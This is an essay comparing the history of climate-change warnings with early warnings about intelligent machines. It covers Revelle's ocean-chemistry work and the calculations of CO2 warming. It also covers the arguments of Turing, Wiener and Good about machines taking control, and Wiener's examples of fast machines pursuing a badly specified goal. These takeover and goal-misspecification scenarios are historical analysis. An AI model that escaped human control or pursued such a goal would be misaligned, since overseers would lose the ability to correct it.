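# Why climate warnings built institutions while warnings about intelligent machines did not

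## The two histories in outline

In the middle of the twentieth century, a handful of scientists warned of two dangers that were still far off. One was that carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas would warm the Earth. The other was that machines might come to think better than their builders, or act in ways that nobody could stop. Governments have since set up official bodies to assess both dangers, but they took much longer to do so for intelligent machines. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for the world's governments, dates from 1988, about thirty years after the first modern warnings about carbon dioxide. Governments took no comparable step on intelligent machines until 2023 at the earliest, more than seventy years after a computer scientist first warned about them.

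### What the warnings were about

Carbon dioxide warms the Earth by slowing the escape of heat. Sunlight passes through the air and warms the land and sea, which release the energy as infrared radiation, a kind of light the eye cannot see. In the early 1800s the French scientist Joseph Fourier asked why the sunlit Earth does not grow as hot as the Sun. He concluded that this "dark radiation" carries the heat away, according to Global Warming Science's *The History of the Greenhouse Effect*. John Tyndall demonstrated in 1859 that some gases block part of it. Carbon dioxide is one of them, while the nitrogen and oxygen that make up nearly all of the air let infrared through, which is why a trace gas can matter so much. When the amount of carbon dioxide rises, less heat reaches space, so the surface warms until the outgoing radiation again balances the incoming sunlight. Scientists measure the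 gas in parts per million (ppm), the number of carbon dioxide molecules in every million molecules of air. Ancient ice shows that the level in the early industrial period was about 290 ppm, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Timeline (Milestones)* (2025). By May 2013 it had reached 400 ppm at the main measuring station, in Hawaii, an increase of more than a third.

A machine-intelligence warning is a warning that machines may come to outthink people or escape human control, even if nobody intends harm. A warning about jobs is different, because the machine does what its owner wants and the harm falls on the worker it replaces. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave both kinds of warning. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he told readers to expect "an abrupt and final cessation"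 of demand for purely repetitive factory labour. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines may act too fast for people to understand and correct them in time. Misuse is a third concern, in which a person with bad intentions has a machine that does what he wants. Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that when a group of leading AI researchers reviewed the long-term prospects of their field, one subgroup took up loss of control and another took up criminals and hostile governments. The distinction matters for any count of delays, because an official body that studied unemployment or computer crime would not have addressed the worry about control.

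### Two timelines

Greenhouse warming was an old idea by the 1950s. The historian Spencer Weart (2007), in the *Introduction* to his online history of climate science, traces it to a Swedish scientist's paper of 1896, which most researchers thought implausible for half a century. Money from military agencies with an interest in the weather and the seas then paid for better measurements and calculations, and scientists returned to the question. The main steps from there to a treaty were these:

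- 1957: Roger Revelle and Hans Suess, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, publish a paper on carbon dioxide and the oceans.
- 1958: Charles David Keeling begins daily measurements of carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii.
- 1965: Science advisers to the US president issue the first government warning about warming.
- 1979: A report from the US National Academy of Sciences finds it highly credible that doubled carbon dioxide would bring 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming.
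- 1985: Experts at a conference in Villach, Austria, declare that some warming seems inevitable and call on governments to consider agreements to restrict emissions.
- 1988: Two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, found the IPCC.
- 1992: A conference in Rio de Janeiro produces the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of later climate agreements.

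Keeling's first carbon dioxide reading, in March 1958, was 313 ppm, according to UCAR's *History of Climate Science Research*. Borenstein (2015), an Associated Press reporter, called the 1965 warning the first climate warning from any government, but the American Institute of Physics leaves it off its list of milestones.

The path was less straight than this list suggests. Weart writes that the scientific groups that reviewed the matter in the late 1960s saw no need for policy, although they did draw official attention to the need for more research. In 1974 some researchers thought that dust and smog were as likely to cool the Earth as carbon dioxide was to warm it. Scientific opinion did not settle on warming as the main risk until around 1977, just eleven years before the IPCC was founded.

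The machine history starts slightly earlier and then has very little in it for a long time:

- 1951: The British mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, discusses on BBC radio the prospect of machines that outstrip human intelligence.
- 1960: Wiener publishes his article on automation in the journal *Science*.
- 1965: The mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, publishes a paper on an "ultraintelligent" machine that could design still better machines.
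- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors found the private Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
- 2009: A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, doubts that large-scale loss of control is likely.
- 2023: Twenty-eight countries sign the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of AI, and governments begin to found AI safety institutes.
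- 2025: The UN General Assembly creates the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence.
- 2026: The UN panel publishes its preliminary report, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July.

Two of these entries need qualification. By its own account, MIRI originally aimed to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI; its work on the dangers came later. The 2009 AAAI panel wanted to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and its co-chairs noted that AI researchers found the pace of their field somewhat disappointing. Bart Selman, one of the co-chairs, recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as too alarmist. The panel still thought more research was worthwhile on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems.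 The climate reviewers had reached a similar conclusion in the late 1960s, when they asked for research but saw no case for policy. However, they took their request to officials, while the AAAI panel mainly addressed its own profession and the public.

### What counts as a warning, an institution and being heeded

In this report, a warning is a public statement that a named cause may bring serious harm, made so that someone will act or investigate. Revelle's early work is a borderline case. In 1956 the magazine Time described how melting icecaps might flood the coasts, but added that Revelle "has not reached the stage of warning against this catastrophe". He meant to keep watching and recording. A year later, *Carbon dioxide exchange between atmosphere and ocean* (Revelle and Suess, 1957) still called the increase in the gas small, but said it might become significant if fuel use kept growing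 exponentially. It pointed to the coming International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme of 1957 and 1958, as the chance to collect the missing data. The paper barely qualifies as a warning, because it clearly calls for investigation but only hints at harm.

Turing is a borderline case for the opposite reason. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another 1951 broadcast, in which he spoke of a "new danger" that could give people anxiety. The harm is clear enough, but in the quoted passage he doesn't ask anyone to do anything about it. If that disqualifies him, the machine count can start with Wiener in 1960, and the result hardly changes.

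An institution is a standing body with an official mandate to assess a risk or to act on it. The IPCC qualifies because its members are states and the UN General Assembly gave it its first task, a review of the science of climate change, its effects and the possible responses. MIRI has no official mandate, and the AAAI panel was neither official nor permanent. The definition also excludes the climate reports of 1965 and 1979, which were single pieces of advice and led to no standing body. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which dates from 1970 and became the world's leading funder of climate research, is harder to classify. It is official and permanent, but it deals with the weather and the oceans in general. Counting it would make the climate delay even shorter.

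The UN's AI panel also meets the test. The United Nations states that the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company, so it is an international body of experts and not an intergovernmental one like the IPCC. *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026), an essay by a company director who invests in AI firms, contrasts the response to climate change with the thin response to loss of control over AI. It calls for an independent scientific body under the United Nations, although the General Assembly had created one ten months earlier. Chatonsky wants more than that panel provides, including assessments every six months and shared methods of testing AI systems, but the contrast between the two responses is now weaker than the essay suggests.

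"Heeded" is the most ambiguous of the three words, because people use it for at least three different outcomes. People may hear a warning, they may found an institution in response, or they may change the behaviour that causes the harm. For carbon dioxide, that change means burning less fossil fuel; for machine intelligence, it means building the machines differently, more slowly or not at all. A warning can succeed in one sense and fail in another. The IPCC was founded in 1988, but the level of carbon dioxide went on rising, so its founding does not prove that the climate warnings were heeded in the third sense.

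### The puzzle

Both sets of warnings reached the public, but the warnings about machines did so earlier. Turing spoke on national radio, Wiener wrote in one of the most widely read scientific journals, and Wilks points out that machines beyond human control became a staple of science fiction, the best known being the murderous computer HAL 9000. Greenhouse warming had no such character, and it drew wide public attention only in the hot summer of 1988. Fame by itself therefore can't explain why the climate warnings led to institutions and the warnings about machines did not.

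The two histories differ in how long institutions took to form after the early warnings. For climate, it took 31 years from the paper by Revelle and Suess to the founding of the IPCC. For machine intelligence, the timeline gives a range from 58 years, between Good's paper and the government initiatives of 2023, to 74 years, between Turing's broadcasts and the UN panel. The puzzle is why one risk had an official assessment body after about three decades and the other only after about six or seven. These figures measure only elapsed time and do not show that the early warnings caused the later bodies. An earlier starting point for climate, such as 1896, would also shrink or even reverse the gap.

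The climate warnings had several things that the machine warnings lacked, which might explain the difference. Physicists could calculate from known laws roughly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide would cause, whereas Turing, Wiener and Good had to reason about machines that did not exist. Keeling's readings also supplied a measured trend within a few years. Chatonsky puts most weight on measurement, arguing that climate has thermometers, satellites and ice cores, while AI has nothing so easy to read. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an essay on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, adds that AI research lacks any widely accepted method of long-term forecasting.

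Climate also had a sponsoring discipline, an established science that treats a risk as its own subject and supplies the staff, instruments and money to study it. Meteorologists and oceanographers already had weather stations and ships. The obvious candidate for machine intelligence was AI research, but its researchers lacked distance from the product. An AI researcher who warned about AI was casting doubt on his own work, whereas a geophysicist could warn about coal without questioning how he made his living.

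The remaining two explanations concern governments. National scientific assessments, in which appointed experts judge the state of knowledge for decision-makers, informed American officials about global warming long before any world body on the subject existed. Intergovernmental adoption came last, when organisations whose members are states made global warming part of their own work.

Rival explanations include the low standing of the people who warned about machines, the failed AI forecasts that made new ones hard to believe, and the lack, for decades, of any problem about the danger that a researcher could work on. All of these explanations can be partly true, and some depend on others. Keeling's readings would have alarmed nobody who doubted that carbon dioxide traps heat, and a national academy can assess only a question that somebody has already researched. Two histories are too few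 to separate so many causes, since climate and AI differ in nearly all of these respects. Other risks can help to separate them, such as a danger that had a calculable mechanism but no measured trend, or one that had a strong discipline whose own members made the product.

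## What Revelle, Turing, Wiener and Good claimed

### The oceans and the 1957 paper

Carbon dioxide could become a danger only if it stayed in the air, and in the mid-1950s most scientists assumed it would not. The oceans contain far more of the gas than the atmosphere does, so it seemed obvious that they would absorb whatever came out of chimneys and exhaust pipes. As Weart explains in the American Institute of Physics' *Roger Revelle's Discovery* (2021), scientists had to get past this argument before they would take greenhouse warming seriously. The argument had little evidence behind it, since estimates of how long carbon dioxide stayed in the air before entering the sea ranged from 16 hours to about 1,000 years.

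Revelle, who directed the Scripps Institution, had hired the chemist Hans Suess to work with carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. Cosmic rays constantly make new carbon-14 in the air. Coal and oil contain none, because all of it decayed during their long burial, so burning them dilutes the carbon-14 in the atmosphere. Suess detected this dilution in recent wood in 1955. From carbon-14 data, he and Revelle estimated that an average molecule of carbon dioxide spends about ten years in the air before it dissolves in the sea, and that the oceans turn over completely in several hundred years. Most people expected industry to grow slowly, and at that pace the sea seemed able to absorb carbon dioxide as fast as industry emitted it.

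But carbon dioxide also leaves the sea, and only the net uptake reduces the amount in the air. Seawater is buffered, meaning it resists changes in acidity. Dissolved carbon dioxide reacts with carbonate to form bicarbonate, which holds the carbon in the sea. As the carbonate is used up, more of the carbon remains as dissolved gas, which can escape back into the air. Revelle had studied this chemistry in the 1930s and returned to it after the nuclear tests at Bikini atoll in 1946. He now calculated that air and water would be back in balance once the sea had absorbed only about a tenth as much gas as a simple calculation would suggest.

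Oceanographers measure this resistance with the Revelle factor, the percentage rise in the pressure of carbon dioxide divided by the percentage rise in total dissolved carbon in the surface water. It is typically between 8 and 13. With a factor of 10, a 10% rise in carbon dioxide in the air raises the dissolved carbon in the surface water by only 1%.

Suppose, in round numbers, that the air holds 600 units of carbon, the surface water holds 900, and people add another 100. If air and water gained the same percentage, the water would take 60 units and the air would keep 40. With a Revelle factor of 10, the air gains 14.5% and the water only 1.45%, so the air keeps 87 units and the water takes 13. The deep ocean would eventually take much more. If the whole ocean held sixty times as much carbon as the air and mixed completely, the air would keep only about 14 of the 100 units. But complete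 mixing takes centuries, and in the meantime most of the gas stays in the air.

Revelle reached this conclusion late. In the archives, Weart found that the key paragraph was on a different kind of paper from the rest and had been taped onto an earlier draft. Most of the published text around it still reflected the belief that the oceans were absorbing nearly all the carbon dioxide, so later readers could take opposite findings from the same article. Bolin and Bischof, writing in *Tellus*, where it had appeared, cited it for the opinion that most of the gas "must have been absorbed by the ocean". Science News summarises the article as reporting that the oceans take up less than scientists had thought.

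The paper's forecast was mild. Revelle redrew his curve of future carbon dioxide and found that the level should rise after all, but he assumed that industry would keep emitting the gas at the same rate. On that assumption, the level would flatten out after a few centuries, at most 40% higher. Before sending the paper off, he added his remark about exponential growth in fuel use, which doesn't fit well with the curve's assumption of constant emissions.

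The paper's most famous words are in its conclusion, where Revelle wrote that human beings were carrying out a "large scale geophysical experiment" that nobody could repeat. He had used almost the same words in Congress early in 1956, months before he submitted the paper, so the sentence was not an afterthought like the paragraph on chemistry.

### Revelle before Congress

Revelle was more vivid when he spoke to politicians. On 8 February 1956 he told the House Committee on Appropriations, which controls federal spending, that by 2010 people would have added about 1,700 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air, 70% of the amount already there. "Now, nobody knows what this will do," he said, according to the extract in the climate history blog post *Roger Revelle sexes up the dossier to House Committee on Appropriations* (All Our Yesterdays, 2025). He said it might cause "a remarkable change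 in climate". His example, which was close to a benefit, was that the Arctic Ocean might become navigable, with ships moving freely along the coasts of Russia and Alaska.

In the same year Revelle told Congress that carbon dioxide in the air might rise by 25% by 2000. This figure seems to exclude the gas that the sea and plants would absorb, while the 70% includes everything people would emit. According to Weart, the rise reached 25% in 2010, about ten years later than Revelle had suggested. His guess was better than the one in the paper because he allowed for growth in fuel use.

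Revelle spoke to senators in March 1956, and newspapers reported it. The Los Angeles Times ran the story on page 25 under the headline "Gas fumes suspected as factor in climate", according to All Our Yesterdays' *Scientist explains climate change to US senators* (2023). At a hearing on 1 May 1957, he warned that warming could turn southern California and most of Texas into "real deserts", according to Johnson's *In 1957, Climate Scientist Warned Congress...* (2020). The hearing was about the research programme for which he wanted money, as the title of the House Committee on Appropriations' *Report on International Geophysical Year* (1957) shows.

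In March 1956, at a planning meeting for the programme, Revelle and Suess had argued that scientists should measure carbon dioxide in the sea and the air simultaneously around the world. All Our Yesterdays quotes the plan's ultimate goal, which was to understand the probable effects of the next fifty years of emissions on climate. Keeling's measurements followed two years later.

### Turing and Wiener

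Turing gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) to a very different audience, as a guest on The '51 Society, a radio discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. A panel discussed each guest's talk, and its regular members included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

Turing described ways a machine might learn from experience and so improve. Once such machines existed, he thought, they "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so at some stage people "should have to expect the machines to take control". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, lists this as a prediction of a potentially rapid move from machine intelligence to machine takeover. The last step is the weakest, because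 a machine that thinks better than people does not necessarily control anything, and Turing did not explain how it would gain control. He also gave no date and proposed no precaution.

Wiener offered much more of an argument. His 1960 article grew out of a lecture he gave in December 1959 to a committee on science and human welfare, at the Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. He began by rejecting the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His evidence was a checkers (draughts) program that used the record of past games to adjust the weight it gave to features such as the number of pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Chess programs were still at the level of a fair amateur. Friends of Wiener's expected master-level play in 10 to 25 years, but he declined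 to make his own forecast.

Wiener concluded from the checkers program that when a machine works out its own policy, its designer no longer understands many of the steps by which it reaches its decisions. Because such a machine is also fast, he argued, its operator may not understand the danger until the machine has finished, even if the operator could have switched it off at any time. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a neurological condition in which a patient has healthy muscles but cannot stand because he has no sense of where his limbs are.

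A machine's speed is dangerous only if it is doing the wrong thing, and Wiener gave two examples of how that could happen without malice. In the first, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner by making unsaleable bottles before he realises he should have stopped it. In the second, more serious example, a machine learns to fight a nuclear war through war games, because nobody could give it real experience. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of "national survival". Wiener advised that before starting a machine nobody can interrupt in time, we should be quite sure that its purpose is the one we really desire.

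Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* four months later. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine can do nothing until someone tells it how to proceed, and that any intentions it seems to have are either its programmer's or subsidiary ones derived from those by rules the programmer has specified. To think otherwise, he believed, was to believe in magic or to deny that human beings have a will.

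Samuel's argument answers the fear that a machine could form a will of its own, but Wiener's examples do not depend on that. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to do. The danger would lie in Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions, because a programmer who specifies the rules may not foresee everything that follows from them. Still, Samuel's position made practical sense in 1960. If every fault in a machine's behaviour starts with a person's instructions, the remedy is to write better instructions, which was already a programmer's job.

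Samuel did not change his mind. He began the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) by calling AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he commented on a calmer paper that Wiener had written in 1952, when Wiener thought computers were too simple compared with the brain to have an independent will. Samuel called Wiener's later concern an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified".

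Revelle also had doubters. Ernest Anderson of the Los Alamos laboratory questioned the idea that 80% of the added carbon dioxide would remain in the air, pointing out that nobody knew how much of it forests and other plants took up. Scientists could investigate that question, whereas no measurement that Samuel or Wiener proposed would have settled their disagreement about whether a machine can do anything its programmer has not put into it. Samuel's checkers program had already beaten him, and the two men still drew opposite conclusions from it.

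### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good first put forward his argument several years before the paper that made it famous. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) he wrote that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The result might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race". He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) gave a more cheerful version in the collection *The Scientist Speculates*. He suggested that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine as bright as a baby would then cost many times more, and one as bright as the baby Newton only a little more than that. People could educate this last machine and ask it to design a larger one, and science would develop explosively.

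His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which some catalogues date to 1966, contains the fullest statement. The argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself.
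3. The better machine could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

The third step depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, which Good did not establish. The fourth contains the only warning, phrased as a condition. People who quote the passage often omit this warning and the paper's first sentence, but Gizmodo includes both. The first sentence favors building the machine: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good*, a catalogue of predictions, now lists this as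 a failed forecast.

Most of the paper is about how to build such a machine. The section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four of its roughly fifty pages, compared with about twenty for a section on cell assemblies, groups of brain cells that act together. Good had tried out the material on specialists. According to his note in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, the paper originated in a conference on biocommunications in October 1962 and a meeting of electrical engineers in January 1963.

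### The texts side by side

The table compares the four men's claims on six points. Revelle's column covers his paper with Suess and his 1956 and 1957 testimony.

| | Revelle | Turing, 1951 | Wiener, 1960 | Good, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity named | Carbon dioxide in the air: up to 40% more in the paper, 25% more in testimony | None | None for the danger itself | None for the danger itself |
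| Date given | A few centuries in the paper; 2000 and 2010 in testimony | None | None of his own; friends' estimate of 10 to 25 years for master chess | Probably before 2000 |
| Cause | Burning coal, oil and gas | Machines that learn and outthink people | Fast machines with a badly chosen purpose | A machine that designs better machines |
| What people could check within ten years | Whether the gas was building up in the air | Whether machines could learn | Whether learning machines surprised their makers | Very little, before such a machine existed |
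| Who was addressed | Earth scientists; members of Congress | Radio listeners and a panel of academics | Scientists | Brain researchers and engineers |
| What was asked for | Money and measurements | Nothing | Care over a machine's purpose | Early construction of the machine |

Revelle's numbers were less solid than they look in a table. The figures in the paper differ from those in the testimony, and nobody could check within ten years whether extra carbon dioxide would create deserts. People could check only the first step in his argument, the build-up of the gas. Wiener's argument also had a first step that people could check, the checkers program, and it had already passed its test. But each new reading of carbon dioxide showed how far the build-up had gone, while nobody could work out from a win at checkers how near a dangerous machine was.

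The audiences and requests differ even more. Revelle asked a committee that controlled money for a sum it could approve, to be spent in a programme already under way. Turing and Good asked no government for anything. Wiener wanted scientists to "exert the full strength of our imagination" about where new techniques might lead, which no official could budget for. He also described a problem in his article that engineers might have studied, how to keep control of a machine that works faster than its operator, but he did not propose research on it.

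### Were Revelle and Good giving warnings?

Revelle's paper only hints at harm, and its later fame makes it hard to judge as a warning. Weart argues that the word "experiment" sounded benign and progressive to scientists in the 1950s, and that Revelle only meant to point out a fascinating opportunity for research. A historian he cites judged the paper to be "basically a grant proposal". As late as 1966 Revelle wrote that the rise in carbon dioxide deserved "more curiosity than apprehension", although he added that even a small warming could shift rainfall. The paper attracted little notice when it appeared. Two years later, Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson in Stockholm explained the seawater chemistry clearly and took exponential industrial growth into account. The small community of geophysicists began to see only then that the oceans would not absorb all the emissions. Later readers, who knew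 this, read Revelle's sentence about an "experiment" as a warning.

Revelle's testimony has a better claim than the paper to be called a warning. *One Big Greenhouse* (Time, 1956) held that he had not yet reached the stage of warning, but it also reported his view that burning fuel might have "a violent effect on the earth's climate" in 50 years or so. A year later he told the House committee about deserts in California and Texas to obtain money for investigation, which meets the definition. The testimony counts as a warning even if it also served his interests. Suspicion of his motives is reasonable, because a scientist who wants funds has a reason to mention dramatic possibilities, and in 1956 he had been just as ready to mention open shipping lanes. The climate count can therefore still start in 1957, with the May hearing instead of the paper. Rejecting the testimony as well would move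 the start to the presidential advisers' report of 1965 and cut the delay before the IPCC from 31 years to 23.

Good hoped for the machine and also warned about it. In 1959 he named extermination as a possible outcome and suggested a precaution against it. His 1965 paper is harder to count as a warning. In it he mentions control as a condition for success, but he asks for the machine to be built early, which would have hastened what later writers cite him as warning against. If that paper is excluded, the shortest delay on the machine side is 63 years, from Wiener's 1960 article to the government initiatives of 2023, rather than 58 years counting from Good.

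Stricter definitions therefore leave the gap between the two histories in place and may widen it. They also make it harder to argue that climate scientists succeeded because their warning was clearer or more frightening. Turing spoke of machines taking control and Wiener of a threat to national survival, while Revelle was still unsure whether to expect open water in the Arctic or deserts. Revelle's advantage was that he needed only money for instruments and was speaking to people who could grant it.

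## Calculable mechanisms and machines that did not yet exist

Revelle could tell Congress what his instruments were for because other scientists had already worked out why the readings would matter. By the time he testified in 1957, at least four people had calculated how much the Earth would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled, and their answers ranged from 2 to 6°C. Nobody had made a comparable calculation about intelligent machines. One possible explanation for the warnings' different fates is that only the climate danger had a calculable mechanism, meaning a causal chain whose links people can compute from known laws and check one at a time.

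### From carbon dioxide to degrees

Burning fuel adds carbon dioxide to the air, the extra gas holds back heat, and the surface warms. Physicists can test the second step without waiting for the climate to change, by passing infrared light through a sample of the gas and recording how much it absorbs at each wavelength. Radiative transfer, the theory used to calculate the flow of heat through the atmosphere from these measurements, has been tested many times in other settings. According to Physics Today's *Infrared radiation and planetary temperature*, engineers rely on it in devices from microwave ovens to heat-seeking missiles.

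Scientists now express the middle link as radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by an added gas, in watts per square metre. For carbon dioxide they often use an approximation that Gunnar Myhre and colleagues published in 1998:

forcing = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

Here C₀ is the starting level of the gas, C is the new level and ln is the natural logarithm. If the level doubles, C/C₀ is 2, its logarithm is 0.693, and the forcing is 3.7 watts per square metre. The last link needs a second number, the warming that each watt eventually produces. At 0.8°C per watt, a doubling leads to about 3°C. The eventual warming from a doubling is called the climate sensitivity.

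The same two steps work for the change so far. The carbon dioxide level was about 280 ppm before industry and is about 430 ppm now. The ratio is 1.54 and its natural logarithm is 0.43, so the forcing is 2.3 watts per square metre and the eventual warming is about 1.8°C. The warming measured today may differ from this because the oceans take a long time to warm, other greenhouse gases add to the effect, and haze from pollution reduces it.

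Scientists can still calculate the warming only within limits, mostly because they know the forcing much better than the warming per watt. The forcing coefficient of 5.35 is based on measured absorption and is accurate to within about 10%. The figure of 0.8°C per watt depends on how water vapour, ice and especially clouds respond to warming, which is hard to predict. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C for climate sensitivity, with a best estimate of 3°C. That range corresponds to about 0.7 to 1.1°C per watt.

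### Four calculations

Arrhenius made the first full attempt in 1896, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature*, while trying to explain the ice ages, a subject of lively arguments at the Physical Society of Stockholm. He had no good laboratory data on how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, so he used measurements of infrared light from the Moon that the American astronomer Samuel Langley had made for another purpose. Moonlight passes through more air when the Moon is low, and through more water vapor on a humid night. By comparing the readings, Arrhenius could estimate how much heat carbon dioxide and water vapor each absorbed.

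Arrhenius then drew up a heat budget by hand for each season and every ten degrees of latitude, treating the atmosphere as a single layer. Because warmer air can hold more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, he assumed constant relative humidity, worked out how much vapour the first warming would add, and calculated the temperature again. For doubled carbon dioxide he found a warming of about 5°C near the equator and 6°C in the far north. He warned that the figure for a doubling was an extrapolation, since Langley's data covered only levels from two-thirds to one and a half times the level at the time. He also noticed that when the gas increases by equal ratios, the temperature rises by nearly equal steps, a relationship the modern formula expresses as a logarithm.

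Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *By the Light of the Silvery Moon*, call Arrhenius "more lucky than right" about the number he calculated. He relied on Langley's measurements, which did not reach the long wavelengths, near 15 microns, where carbon dioxide matters most for warming, and the resulting errors in his absorption figures raised his estimate. His one-layer model of the atmosphere lowered it by leaving out the high, cold, dry air where carbon dioxide has the most effect. Modern absorption data in his own model would have given a modest warming, while his absorption data in a modern model would have given one well above anything the IPCC considers likely.

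Guy Stewart Callendar, an English steam engineer who seems to have taken up meteorology as a hobby, tried again four decades later. Callendar (1938), in *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature*, estimated that people had added 150,000 million tons of carbon dioxide to the air in fifty years and that three-quarters of it was still there. He estimated the resulting warming at 0.003°C a year and thought that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would cause about 2°C of warming. He had better absorption data than Arrhenius but a worse method. As *The Sky is Rising!* (Archer and Pierrehumbert, 2011) explains, he kept the temperature of the air fixed, calculated only how much the ground must warm to shed the extra heat, and left out the additional water vapour.

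Gilbert Plass, a physicist who usually did infrared calculations for weapons engineers, had new laboratory measurements and a computer. In *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climatic Change*, Plass (1956) used them to calculate the upward and downward flow of heat at every kilometre from the ground up to 75 kilometres, for three levels of carbon dioxide. He calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by 3.6°C under clear skies, or 2.5°C with average cloud. He thought the heat flows were accurate to within 4%. But to turn heat into temperature he had to assume how much more heat the surface would lose for each degree of warming, and he admitted that nobody could calculate this accurately until someone had studied the spectrum of water vapour in detail. He wrote that when a better value became available, readers should multiply all his temperatures by the ratio of the new value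 to the old.

In modern units, Plass assumed about 0.43°C of warming per watt, roughly half the value in the example above. His answer is still close to modern estimates because he started with much more extra heat, about 8 watts per square metre under clear skies. He was counting heat at the ground, while modern forcing measures the change in the whole planet's energy balance. So Plass also succeeded partly because his errors offset each other. His forecasts were fairly good too. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, notes that he expected carbon dioxide to rise by 30% over the twentieth century and the Earth to warm by about 1°C. The IPCC's 2007 report put the warming over the past hundred years at about 0.7°C.

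Plass made the same error about the air as Callendar. Warm ground heats the air above it, which rises and carries heat upwards, so the ground and the air must warm together. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, of the US government's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, corrected this in 1967. They divided a column of air into layers, calculated the radiation in each, and mixed the air wherever the temperature fell too steeply with height. They also assumed, as Arrhenius had, that relative humidity stays constant as the air warms. Doubling the carbon dioxide then warmed the surface by about 2.4°C, compared with only about 1.3°C when they kept the amount of water vapour fixed.

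| Calculation | Warming for doubled carbon dioxide | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius, 1896 | 5 to 6°C | Infrared light from the Moon; air as a single layer | Missed the most important wavelengths |
| Callendar, 1938 | 2°C | Better absorption data | Air temperature fixed; no extra water vapour |
| Plass, 1956 | 3.6°C, or 2.5°C with average cloud | Laboratory spectra and a computer; many layers | Air temperature fixed; no extra water vapour |
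| Manabe and Wetherald, 1967 | About 2.4°C | Radiation, rising air and extra water vapour in many layers | One average column; clouds fixed |

The estimates did not move steadily toward a final value. Manabe and Wetherald's careful result is just below the IPCC's present range, while Plass's cruder one for clear skies is inside it. But the method improved, and each of the later calculations had a weakness that a competent physicist could identify and someone else could repair.

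### Fifty years of disbelief

A calculation was not enough to make global warming a credible danger. Arrhenius published one in 1896, but by 1910 most scientists had decided he was wrong. Fleming's *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climate Change* describes the first five decades of the twentieth century as the theory's "eclipse".

The most damaging objection, known as the saturation objection, came from a laboratory in Sweden. In 1900 the physicist Knut Ångström reported that his assistant, a Herr Koch, had sent infrared radiation through a tube holding rather less carbon dioxide than a column of air reaching to the top of the atmosphere. The gas absorbed about 10% of the radiation, and when Koch cut the amount of gas by a third, it still absorbed at least 9.6%. Ångström concluded that a trace of carbon dioxide already blocked all the radiation the gas could block, so adding more would make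 almost no difference. Water vapour seemed to weaken Arrhenius's case further, because on the instruments of the time it appeared to absorb in the same parts of the spectrum. Other scientists added that the oceans would take up the extra gas, or that a warmer, damper world would have more clouds to reflect sunlight.

Weart (2018) explains in *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* that Koch overrated the precision of his experiment, since the absorption must really have fallen to about 9%. But even a perfect measurement would have misled Ångström, because the atmosphere does not behave like gas in a single tube. Heat works its way up through many layers and escapes to space from the thin air near the top, which contains very little water vapour. Adding carbon dioxide raises the height from which heat escapes. The air there is colder and gives off less heat, so the planet must warm until it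 again loses as much heat as it receives. This happens even if the lower air is completely opaque.

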